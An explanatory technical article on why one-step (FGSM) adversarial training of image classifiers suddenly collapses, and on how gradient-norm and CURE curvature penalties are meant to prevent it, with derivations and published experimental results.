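# Gradient-norm and curvature penalties in one-step adversarial training

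## Why can training on one-step attacks suddenly stop working?

Adversarial training makes image classifiers resist small, malicious changes to their inputs by training them on images that an attack has altered. The thorough version computes each altered image in several steps, which is slow. One-step adversarial training uses a single step and takes a fraction of the time, but partway through a run that seemed to be going well, the classifier can lose all its resistance to stronger attacks within one epoch (one pass through the training data). Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

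Researchers have tried remedies including two penalties on the input gradient, which is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the image's pixels. The gradient-norm penalty penalises the size of that gradient. CURE (curvature regularisation) penalises how much the gradient changes when the image changes slightly. Why either might help depends on what a single step assumes about the network and how that assumption fails.

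### Adversarial examples and two ways to make them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this weakness to the way small changes add up across many input dimensions. If a linear model has n weights of average magnitude m, shifting each input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. For an image, the total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size changes the output far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

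The perturbation radius ε is the most an attack may change any pixel value. Papers usually give it as a fraction of the pixel range. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attack raise or lower each value by up to eight. This limit on the perturbation δ is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and the images it allows form a box around the original.

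Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that keep the loss ℓ low even at the worst point of this box:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, and E the average over the data. The inner maximisation plays the attacker and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. Solving the inner problem exactly is out of reach for deep networks, so every practical method approximates it, and the methods differ mainly in how much computation they spend on the approximation. (Below, ℓ(x) is short for ℓ(x, y; θ).)

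Projected gradient descent, or PGD, spends a lot. It starts at the image or at a random point of the box and repeats the update

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ℓ(x + δ)), −ε, ε )

where α is a step size, usually smaller than ε, and clipping returns any pixel that has left the box to its edge. Each step computes a fresh gradient at the current point, so the attack can change course as it goes. PGD also serves as the examiner once training is over. PGD-50-10, a common test, takes 50 steps from each of 10 random starts. Accuracy on images altered by a named attack is robust accuracy, and accuracy on unchanged images is clean accuracy.

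The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one full-sized step and stops:

δ = ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

Training on one-step attacks takes much less computation than training on multi-step attacks. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) explains that an attack of N steps makes training take roughly N times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step needs its own backward pass through the network. FGSM training needs two backward passes per image, one for the perturbation and one for the weights, so an epoch takes as much computation as two ordinary epochs. Wong, Rice and Kolter trained a classifier on a single graphics card in about 12 minutes with FGSM and about 69 minutes with seven-step PGD, using the same speed-ups for both. But the classifier trained with plain FGSM ended with 0% accuracy against PGD.

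### When one step is enough

FGSM is not merely a crude version of PGD. Under one condition it solves the inner problem exactly. Suppose the loss is linear everywhere within the radius, so that for every permitted δ

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + ⟨∇ℓ(x), δ⟩

The inner product is a sum over pixels, Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel i. The limit ε applies to each pixel separately, so each term can be maximised on its own. The FGSM step does this by setting δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. It raises the linearised loss by ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, the radius times the sum of the absolute derivatives, which is the most any perturbation in the box can achieve. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that FGSM actually gives the most damaging perturbation for logistic regression, where the loss depends on the image only through a single linear score.

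A deep network is not linear, but it can be nearly linear within a small enough box around an image. One-step training relies on this local linearity, which means that the input gradient hardly changes within the perturbation radius. Training on FGSM examples is then close to training on the worst examples in the box. If the gradient changes substantially within the box, its value at the original image is a poor guide to the rest of the box, and the network trains on examples that may be quite harmless. Because every training update changes the network, it can also change how locally linear the network is.

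Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured it with a quantity they called gradient alignment:

E[ cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) ) ]

The random vector η picks a point uniformly from the box around the image, and the average runs over images and over such points. If the loss is linear in the box, the two gradients coincide and the cosine is 1. If the gradients are nearly at right angles, it is close to 0. The measure ignores the length of the gradients and compares only their directions. (The authors also turned it into a penalty of their own, GradAlign.)

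Alignment is high before training starts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They also proved that in a randomly initialised network with a single convolutional layer, alignment is at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and image patches, however large the radius. So FGSM training starts under favourable conditions, which fits the observation that it fails late in a run and not at the start.

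### The course of a collapse

One of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs shows the failure most clearly. They trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, at a radius of 8/255, and tracked it on the test images. For more than twenty epochs, the average loss under PGD never exceeded the average loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so PGD's extra steps added almost nothing to the attack.

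Around epoch 23, PGD accuracy fell abruptly from 40.1% to 0%, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. In the same epoch, gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, and the FGSM and PGD perturbations stopped pointing in the same direction. Such networks score about 86.7% on unchanged images (the plain FGSM networks in the same study averaged 85%), so the training attack was no longer doing any damage. Someone who measured only FGSM accuracy would have concluded that the network had become much more robust.

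In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) reproduced the collapse with a similar network at the same radius, at epoch 13 of a longer schedule. They then tested perturbations along the FGSM direction at different fractions of the full length. Before the collapse, longer perturbations did more harm, as expected. Afterwards, the most harmful perturbation was about 20% of the full length, and accuracy recovered as the perturbation grew beyond that. The network had learned to classify correctly at the full length, where all its training examples lay, but made errors at shorter lengths.

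This also explains why the run seldom repairs itself. The training examples no longer fool the network, so training on them does little to restore its lost robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes the final state as training on effectively clean data. When Pan repeated the experiment with much more frequent checkpoints, three runs that differed only in their random seed all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. The steep part of the collapse lasted only 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Logs that record one value per epoch miss this earlier decline, which is one reason the failure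 looks sudden.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse even in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer and four filters, at a radius of 10/255. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector known for amplifying fine-grained noise. With such a filter, a tiny random change to the image switches many of the network's units on or off, which changes the direction of the input gradient. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a similar filter that caused the collapse in deep networks, so the small example shows how local linearity can break but doesn't prove that it breaks the same way in a ResNet.

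In catastrophic overfitting, the network overfits to the weak attack rather than to the training images, and it suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks on both training and test images. Robust overfitting is a different problem, in which robust accuracy on the test images declines gradually when adversarial training runs for too long, while staying higher on the training images.

### Why a larger radius makes it likelier

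The reason a large radius is dangerous appears when one keeps the next term of the Taylor expansion, the one that the linear approximation drops:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ⟨∇ℓ(x), δ⟩ + ½⟨δ, Hδ⟩

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels and describes the loss's curvature. For an FGSM step, δ equals ε times a vector of signs, so the linear term grows in proportion to ε and the curvature term in proportion to ε². Going from 8/255 to 16/255 therefore doubles the linear term, which FGSM takes into account, and quadruples the curvature term, which it neglects. No permitted perturbation is longer than the full FGSM step, which ends in a corner of the box, at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from an image with d pixel values.

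The formula strictly holds only for twice-differentiable functions, which excludes ReLU networks because ReLU has a kink at zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured the error of the linear approximation directly, on 512 test images at ε = 8/255. They set varying fractions of each perturbation to zero, which changed its length but kept its largest entry at ε. The error depended strongly on length in both ordinarily trained and PGD-trained networks. It was also much higher along FGSM directions, which the one-step method trains on, than towards random corners of the box.

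The argument concerns a fixed network, and training could in principle keep the curvature low enough to compensate. In practice, plain FGSM training collapses above a certain radius. This limit was 6/255 in the CIFAR-10 setup of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, and 5/255 in that of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who used a different learning-rate schedule and 200 epochs instead of 30. Adding a second attack step raises this limit but does not remove it. Two-step PGD training worked at 8/255, but at 16/255 its robust accuracy averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points, because some runs collapsed but not others.

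The threshold also varies between datasets. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse of plain FGSM training at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255.

### What a random start can and cannot do

Wong and colleagues, who gave catastrophic overfitting its name, also proposed the best-known cheap remedy. They moved the image to a random point η of the box first and took the gradient step from there:

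δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ℓ(x + η)), −ε, ε )

At a radius of 8/255 with a step of α = 10/255, adding a random start to FGSM training raised PGD accuracy from 0% to 46.06% without extra computation. They concluded that this method was as effective as PGD training, which overstated their results, since seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% under the same accelerated schedule. They suspected that the random start helped by exposing the network to perturbations from the whole box, while plain FGSM produces only corners.

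Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by pushing every perturbation from ten-step PGD training out to a corner. Robust accuracy came to 50.64%, against 50.48% for the unmodified method, so variety was not what mattered. Their alternative was length. A random start followed by clipping leaves many pixels short of the edge, and with the recommended step the typical perturbation is about as long as an FGSM step of 7/255 instead of 8/255. The two should then perform alike, and they did: plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness at all reached 45.35%, the random start 45.60%, and the full FGSM step 36.35%. (All three figures come from runs with early stopping, which halts training when PGD accuracy on some training images drops.)

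On this account a random start should help only a little, and the experiments agree. On CIFAR-10, a random start with a step of 1.25ε raised the largest ε at which training worked from 6/255 to only 9/255, and robust accuracy was back at 0% at 10/255. With a larger step, training fails at a smaller ε. Wong and colleagues recorded a collapse at 8/255 when they doubled the step to 16/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, the random start even appeared to do harm, with a robust accuracy of 0.1% against 20.6% for plain FGSM, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the comparison over several seeds because the runs took too much computation.

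Deliberately shortening the step means the network trains against a smaller box than the one an attacker may use. Early stopping preserves some robustness in a run that would otherwise fail, but the network has not finished learning. At 16/255, FGSM with a random start and early stopping reached 22.24%, while ten-step PGD training reached 30.65%.

### From the symptom to a penalty

Andriushchenko and Flammarion inferred from their measurements that a better remedy would keep the full step and preserve the condition that makes it accurate. After the collapse, the input gradients change drastically within the box, so adding a term to the training loss that keeps them steady might prevent the collapse. Penalties of this kind already existed as standalone defences.

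If the gradients change abruptly when training fails, constraining them during training may prevent the failure. This inference is reasonable but not certain. In the epoch-23 run, alignment and robustness fell together, so we can't tell which drives the other. Pan's finer record gives more support, because the attack directions drifted apart before robustness was lost, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that this kind of divergence tracks gradient alignment very closely. The size of the gradient is a less obvious target, because in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run it rose sharply only after PGD accuracy had already reached zero.

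## What does penalising the size of the input gradient do?

The gradient-norm penalty adds the term λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖² to the training loss, where ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ is the Euclidean (l2) length of the input gradient and λ is the penalty weight. Training then favours networks whose loss changes slowly when the pixels change. Researchers first used the penalty to improve accuracy on new data, and later as a defence against attacks. In 2020, nearly thirty years after its first use, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added it to FGSM training to see whether it would prevent catastrophic overfitting.

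### How gradient size limits the damage

Write g for the input gradient ∇ℓ(x). On a linear loss, as the derivation of FGSM showed, an attack limited to ε per pixel can raise the loss by at most ε times the l1 norm, ‖g‖₁. If the limit of ε applies instead to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the best choice points straight along the gradient, δ = εg/‖g‖₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no other perturbation of that length does more, so

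max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of ⟨g, δ⟩ = ε‖g‖₂

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that, to first order, an attack whose lp norm is limited to ε raises the loss by ε times the lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

A squared l2 penalty therefore matches attacks with a limit on Euclidean length, while FGSM and the usual PGD tests have a limit per pixel. The two norms can differ a lot. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. A gradient with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere has an l2 norm of 1 and an l1 norm of 1. A gradient with 3,072 equal entries of about 0.018 also has an l2 norm of 1, but its l1 norm is about 55. The penalty is the same for both, although a per-pixel attack raises the loss 55 times as much in the second case. In general

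‖g‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖g‖₂

for an image with d values, so shrinking the l2 norm lowers the ceiling on the l1 norm without fixing its value. In practice the mismatch seems to matter little. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared networks trained in different ways, the average l1 and l2 norms were almost exactly proportional, and penalising either one gave nearly the same results. That is what one would expect if the entries of the gradient behave like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size.

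Squaring the norm also concentrates the penalty on the images in a batch with the largest gradients. An image whose gradient is ten times as long adds a hundred times as much to the penalty.

The penalty depends only on the gradient at the image itself, so it does not measure local linearity, which is the property that one-step training needs. For example, the one-dimensional loss ½hδ² curves upwards on both sides of the image. Its gradient at δ = 0 is zero, so the penalty is zero for every value of h, yet the loss rises by ½hε² at the edge of the permitted range. A steep but perfectly linear loss incurs a large penalty, even though FGSM finds its worst perturbation exactly. The penalty could still help indirectly, because if gradients stay short throughout the box around an image, the difference between any two of them is also short. But two short gradients can still point in different directions,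 and FGSM uses only the signs of the entries.

### The penalty already present in FGSM training

On a linear loss, FGSM training amounts to ordinary training with an l1 gradient penalty of weight ε, because the FGSM step adds exactly ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ to the loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the first-order equivalence for an early form of FGSM training that averages the clean and the perturbed loss, where the weight comes to ε/2. Adding the explicit penalty to FGSM training on a linear loss gives

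ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂²

As long as linearity holds, the last term mostly strengthens the l1 gradient penalty already built into one-step training. When linearity fails after catastrophic overfitting, the loss at x + δ is low however steep the loss is at x, so the built-in penalty disappears. The explicit term is computed from the gradient itself, so it still penalises steepness at x. This is a reason to try the explicit penalty, but it doesn't establish that gradient size is what needs controlling before the collapse.

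### Gradient penalties as a defence in their own right

Drucker and LeCun proposed penalising the input gradient in 1991, under the name double backpropagation. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) describes their method as the earliest known attempt to penalise large derivatives with respect to the input. Drucker and LeCun wanted to narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data, long before adversarial examples were found for deep networks.

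Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, were among the first to test the penalty seriously as a defence. They trained a small convolutional network on three collections of digit and letter images (MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST) for 15,000 batches of 256 images. They chose λ by accuracy on FGSM examples made from other networks, and accepted only values that kept at least 97% of the normal accuracy on clean images. The penalised networks resisted these transferred examples well. FGSM training was sometimes slightly better at perturbations up to 0.3, the size used in its training, and the penalty was generally better beyond that. On SVHN, networks trained with both methods resisted attacks better than networks trained with either alone. But the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, which use the gradients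 of the network under attack.

*Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018) reports a comparable test in which each MNIST network faced PGD examples made from its own gradients, at a radius of 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. The undefended network scored 24.7%, and a network trained with a gradient-norm penalty of λ = 5 scored 88.9%. FGSM training reached 96.0% and PGD training 98.2%. On this easy dataset, the penalty alone made the network much more robust, though less so than adversarial training did.

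Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison on CIFAR-10. They trained many copies of a network with six convolutional layers and a final linear layer, each with one training method at one strength. The methods included l1 and l2 gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training and seven-step PGD training. They then attacked every copy with PGD. At equal accuracy on clean images, networks trained with gradient penalties were about as vulnerable as those trained adversarially. Because they wanted to test the first-order theory rather than recommend a defence, they chose a very small radius, 0.5% of the pixel range or about 1.3/255. This is roughly a sixth of 8/255, and the curvature terms that make one-step training fail matter little at this radius.

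They also found that, as training went on, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images. A small radius does not explain this weakness. The penalty is applied only to training images, and its effect carries over only partly to new ones.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks were small and the attacks were either weak or tightly limited. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) judged that earlier gradient penalties either had not produced significant robustness on complex datasets or had not been tested extensively. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise wrote that methods which regularise the model instead of training it on adversarial examples had not beaten standard adversarial training.

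The penalty did better in a later test, though still not as well as adversarial training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports training a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on unaltered ImageNet pictures with a gradient-norm penalty. Under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks, the model kept 51.58% accuracy at a radius of 4/255, compared with 56.12% for the best adversarially trained model and 0% for an ordinarily trained one. Training with the penalty took about 60% of the computation of adversarial training with three-step PGD. The result shows that robustness gained from a gradient penalty can survive a strong attack. However, both robust models started from pretrained weights and 4/255 is a moderate radius, so it is weak evidence of how a small ResNet trained from scratch would perform at 8/255 or 16/255.

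### One training step with FGSM and the penalty

For each batch, the combined method minimises the average of

ℓ(x + δ) + λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂²

where δ is the full FGSM step. The clean loss ℓ(x) does not appear in this sum, only its gradient. One update goes as follows.

1. Run the clean image x forward through the network, compute ℓ(x), and run backwards to the pixels to obtain g = ∇ℓ(x). Keep the record of this computation, because step 5 needs it.
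2. Form δ = ε · sign(g), add it to the image and clip the result to valid pixel values. From here on, treat δ as a constant.
3. Run x + δ forward and compute the loss ℓ(x + δ).
4. Square the entries of g, add them up, multiply by λ and add the result to the loss from step 3.
5. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights θ. The loss on the perturbed image needs an ordinary backward pass, and the penalty needs a double one.
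6. Move the weights a small step against this derivative.

The gradient from step 1 serves twice, once for its signs and once for its length. Plain FGSM training discards it after step 2.

The extra cost arises in step 5. The penalty is a function of g, and g is itself a derivative that depends on every weight in the network. Its contribution to the update is

∇_θ ‖g‖₂² = 2 (∂g/∂θ)ᵀ g

which contains second derivatives, taken once with respect to the pixels and once with respect to the weights. The full matrix ∂g/∂θ would have one row per pixel value and one column per weight, far too many entries to store. Software avoids building it by computing the product with g directly. It does so by differentiating through the first backward pass as if that pass were part of the network.

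Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes double backpropagation as backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, made of the forward pass followed by the backward pass. Derivatives travel back through the backward pass first and then through the forward pass. For a network of L layers, ordinary training takes 2L − 1 computationally intensive layer operations, such as convolutions, by Etmann's count. Training with a penalty on the gradient of the same loss takes 4L − 1, about twice as many.

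FGSM training already takes more computation than ordinary training because it runs two forward and backward passes per step. By Etmann's count, plain FGSM training takes 4L − 1 operations, and the penalty raises this to 6L − 2, about 50% more. The count excludes computing the weight derivatives and storing intermediate values, so the slowdown in practice can be larger. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that adding the penalty to ordinary training slightly more than doubled the time per batch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a threefold slowdown over plain FGSM training for GradAlign, which also uses double backpropagation but differentiates through gradients at two points instead of one.

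The l1 penalty implicit in FGSM training needs much less computation than a penalty trained by double backpropagation, because the signs of g do not change under tiny changes of the weights, except when an entry crosses zero. Holding δ constant therefore loses nothing on a linear loss, and an ordinary backward pass at x + δ already includes the derivative of ε‖g‖₁. The l2 norm can also be penalised without double backpropagation. A short step of length h along the gradient raises the loss by about h‖g‖₂, so dividing the rise by h and squaring the result gives an estimate of the squared l2 penalty. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) uses such finite differences, which need two ordinary backward passes, on the ground that double backpropagation did not scale to large networks. That was too pessimistic, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion later ran GradAlign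 on ImageNet, but finite differences do take less computation.

The penalty can also guide the training of ReLU networks, even though they are piecewise linear. The derivatives of their outputs with respect to the pixels are constant within each piece and jump at the borders. Etmann shows that these derivatives still respond to small changes in the weights, as the penalty requires, because within a piece they are products of the weights. The jumps make the penalty discontinuous in the weights, but averaging over a batch of images smooths them enough that they cause little trouble.

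### Small gradients without robustness

A network can satisfy a penalty on gradient size without becoming robust. Most attacks follow the input gradient, so they can fail when it doesn't lead to adversarial examples, even if harmful perturbations exist close to the image. This is called gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) says it occurs when the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients in particular can make a network hard to attack with gradient methods but leave it just as vulnerable to small perturbations.

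A two-class example shows how little has to change. Let m be the margin by which the network's score for the correct class exceeds the other score. The usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its input gradient is

∇ℓ = −∇m / (1 + e^m)

At a margin of 2, the factor in front of ∇m has size 0.12. Multiplying all the network's scores by ten raises the margin to 20 and makes ∇m ten times larger, but the input gradient shrinks by a factor of nearly six million. The network still assigns every image the same label, so every adversarial example still works.

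FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so shrinking the gradient does not stop them unless its entries round to zero. The sign is then zero too, and the attack no longer changes the input. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw this with a competing defence, defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another. On two of their datasets, the FGSM gradients of the distilled networks vanished and the "adversarial" images were identical to the originals. The distilled networks looked robust, but perturbations made from a different network fooled them.

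Scaling the scores down also shortens the gradient, because it makes the network less confident about everything. This happened to some extent in Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalised networks, which gave the wrong classes higher probabilities than undefended networks did. A fall in ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂ therefore isn't evidence of robustness.

Several checks can expose masking. According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), gradient-based attacks should do more damage than attacks that use no gradients, and if they don't, that suggests the gradients are misleading. Examples made from a network's own gradients should also do more damage than examples made from other networks. The penalised MNIST network had 88.9% accuracy on its own PGD examples and at least 96.3% on examples from every other network in the comparison, so it passes the second check.

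*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes defences designed to hide their gradients from those that come to hide them through training, for instance because the gradients end up pointing the wrong way. Catastrophic overfitting resembles the second kind, except that it defeats only the single-step attack, while PGD still succeeds. If the penalty shortened the gradient at x and left its signs uninformative, it would undermine one-step training as well as the evaluation, because the training examples would also be harmless.

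## What does CURE penalise, and how was it changed for use with FGSM training?

CURE penalises the change in the input gradient between an image and a nearby point, so it measures curvature, which the gradient-norm penalty does not. For a one-pixel image with loss aδ + ½kδ², where a is the slope at δ = 0 and k is the curvature, the gradient changes by kh over a step of length h. The CURE penalty is therefore k²h², which does not depend on a.

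Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed CURE as an alternative to adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later combined it with FGSM training, changing both the step length and the loss to which the penalty is added.

### Curvature before and after adversarial training

CURE came from a study of how adversarial training changes a network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and fine-tuned them for 10 to 20 epochs on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They then estimated the eigenvalues of the input Hessian, the matrix H from the earlier Taylor expansion, at 100 test images. Each eigenvalue gives the curvature of the loss along one direction. In the original networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero. After fine-tuning,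 the large ones had shrunk drastically.

The attack results were further evidence of the same change. At a radius of 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy against FGSM but only 0.2% against 20-step PGD. The fine-tuned network kept 61.0% against FGSM and 56.9% against PGD. PGD's extra steps now lowered accuracy only a little further, as one would expect on a nearly linear loss.

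Lower curvature might still have been a by-product of adversarial training rather than the source of the robustness. To test this, the researchers built a penalty that lowers curvature without using adversarial examples in the loss, and checked whether it made models more robust.

### From the Hessian to a difference of two gradients

Call the eigenvalues of H ν₁, …, ν_d. The derivation starts from the sum of their squares, which punishes large curvature of either sign. This sum equals the squared Frobenius norm of H, the sum of the squares of all its entries:

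Σ νᵢ² = trace(H²) = ‖H‖_F²

For a CIFAR-10 image H has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million, which is far too many to compute for every image at every update. Random vectors give a way round this. If the entries of z are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then E[zzᵀ] is the identity matrix, and because H is symmetric

E‖Hz‖² = E[zᵀH²z] = trace(H² E[zzᵀ]) = ‖H‖_F²

The product Hz is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves along z, and two gradients are enough to estimate it:

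Hz ≈ ( ∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x) ) / h

The step h has to be small for this to approximate the second derivative, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not want it too small. In a ReLU network, the gradients of the outputs change only at the borders between linear pieces, and a very short step would usually stay inside one piece. A longer step measures how much the gradient varies over a distance similar to that of an attack.

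Averaging over random directions would take many gradients per image, and since only a few eigenvalues are large, most of those directions would contribute little. The researchers therefore replaced the average with one direction in which they expected high curvature, that of the gradient itself. On CIFAR-10 the cosine between the gradient and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue averaged 0.43 in the original network, ignoring its sign, and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. For two random vectors of this dimension it would be about 0.02. Because they were defending against attacks with a limit per pixel, they used the signs of the gradient, scaled to unit length:

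z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖₂

Using the unscaled gradient direction instead of the signs gave almost identical results. With the constant 1/h² absorbed into the penalty weight λ, original CURE minimises

ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂²

After the last step of the derivation, the penalty is no longer tied exactly to the Frobenius norm. For a unit vector z, ‖Hz‖₂² cannot exceed ‖H‖_F², but it can be much smaller if the loss curves mainly in other directions. A network could therefore flatten its loss along z and leave it curved elsewhere. This did not happen in the experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, where the Frobenius norm, estimated from 100 random directions per image, fell during CURE training together with the penalised quantity.

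Hz is a vector with one entry per pixel, so the penalty covers changes in the gradient perpendicular to the step as well as the curvature of the loss along it. It also depends on both the length and the direction of the gradient, so shortening all gradients lowers the penalty.

### How curvature brings adversarial examples closer

The theoretical case for CURE consists of two bounds on the smallest perturbation that fools a two-class network. Let t be the loss at which the network changes its answer, which is log 2 for the usual log loss, and let c = t − ℓ(x) be the amount by which an attacker has to raise the loss. Write g for ∇ℓ(x), ν for the largest eigenvalue of H (assumed not to be negative) and u for the unit eigenvector that belongs to it. If the loss is exactly quadratic around the image, the shortest successful perturbation r*, measured by Euclidean length, satisfies

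(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 ) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1 )

Both bounds come from solving a quadratic equation. A perturbation of length α can raise a quadratic loss by at most ‖g‖α + ½να², and it reaches this maximum only if the directions of steepest slope and greatest curvature coincide. The attack fails as long as the maximum is below c, which gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, the attacker can move along u, or along −u if the loss slopes upwards that way, which raises the loss by |gᵀu|α + ½να². The length at which this increase reaches c is enough to fool the network, so the shortest successful perturbation cannot be longer.

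Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues illustrated the bounds with ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and gᵀu = 0.5. These values give the following bounds.

| Largest curvature ν | Shortest fooling perturbation, at least | at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Without positive curvature, no perturbation shorter than 1 can succeed. If the curvature is 4 and the loss and its gradient at the image stay the same, some perturbation of length 0.59 is certain to succeed. The lower and upper bounds on the length of the shortest successful perturbation are equal when the gradient points exactly along u.

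The researchers also gave a simpler lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³, and a simpler upper bound, c/|gᵀu|, but both are much weaker than the full formulas. In the example, the lower bound reaches zero at a curvature of only 0.5, and the upper bound does not include curvature, so the argument depends on the full formulas.

It also assumes that the loss is locally quadratic. A real network's loss is only approximately quadratic, and the approximation may not hold all the way to the edge of the permitted box. The comparison holds g and c constant while ν varies, but training changes all three together. The bounds also measure perturbations by Euclidean length. A perturbation that changes every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by ε has a Euclidean length of about 55ε, so a guaranteed distance of 1 protects only against changes of up to about 1/55 per pixel.

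The theorem is also limited for one-step training because it concerns positive curvature, which makes the loss climb faster than its slope predicts. In the collapsed network of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, perturbations did the most harm at about a fifth of the FGSM step and less beyond that, so the loss must have bent downwards at some point. The theorem does not explain that failure, but the penalty still applies to it because squaring removes the sign of the curvature.

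### Fine-tuning with CURE alone

For the main test, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28×10 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned each for 20 epochs on unaltered images with the CURE penalty. The penalty weight was 4 for the ResNet and 8 for the WideResNet. They raised the step h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and kept it there. The robust accuracies below are for 20-step PGD at a radius of 8/255.

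| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Penalising curvature made both networks far more robust than ordinary training did. CURE trailed adversarial training by 7.4 points on the smaller network and 4.4 on the larger, so the researchers were generous in calling the results comparable. They took the adversarial-training figures from earlier work, so the two sets of results also differ in more than the training method. On SVHN, at a radius of 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% against 33% for adversarial training. They suggested that the gap might come from higher-order effects that a second-order analysis leaves out, or from poorly chosen values of λ and h.

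CURE was proposed as a practical method because it needs less computation than training with a strong attack. In the original estimate, the penalty needs two backward passes per update, while a strong attack needs around ten. This somewhat understates CURE's computation, because updating the weights also requires double backpropagation.

CURE acts directly on the gradients that attacks use, so the researchers checked for gradient masking. PGD with 40 and with 100 steps both left the WideResNet with 41.1% accuracy, barely less than the 41.4% after 20 steps. They also tried SPSA, which estimates a direction of attack using only the network's outputs on randomly changed images. It left 44.5% accuracy, more than PGD did, as expected if the gradients are informative. On a batch of 1,000 images, the two attacks reached similar losses on all but a few.

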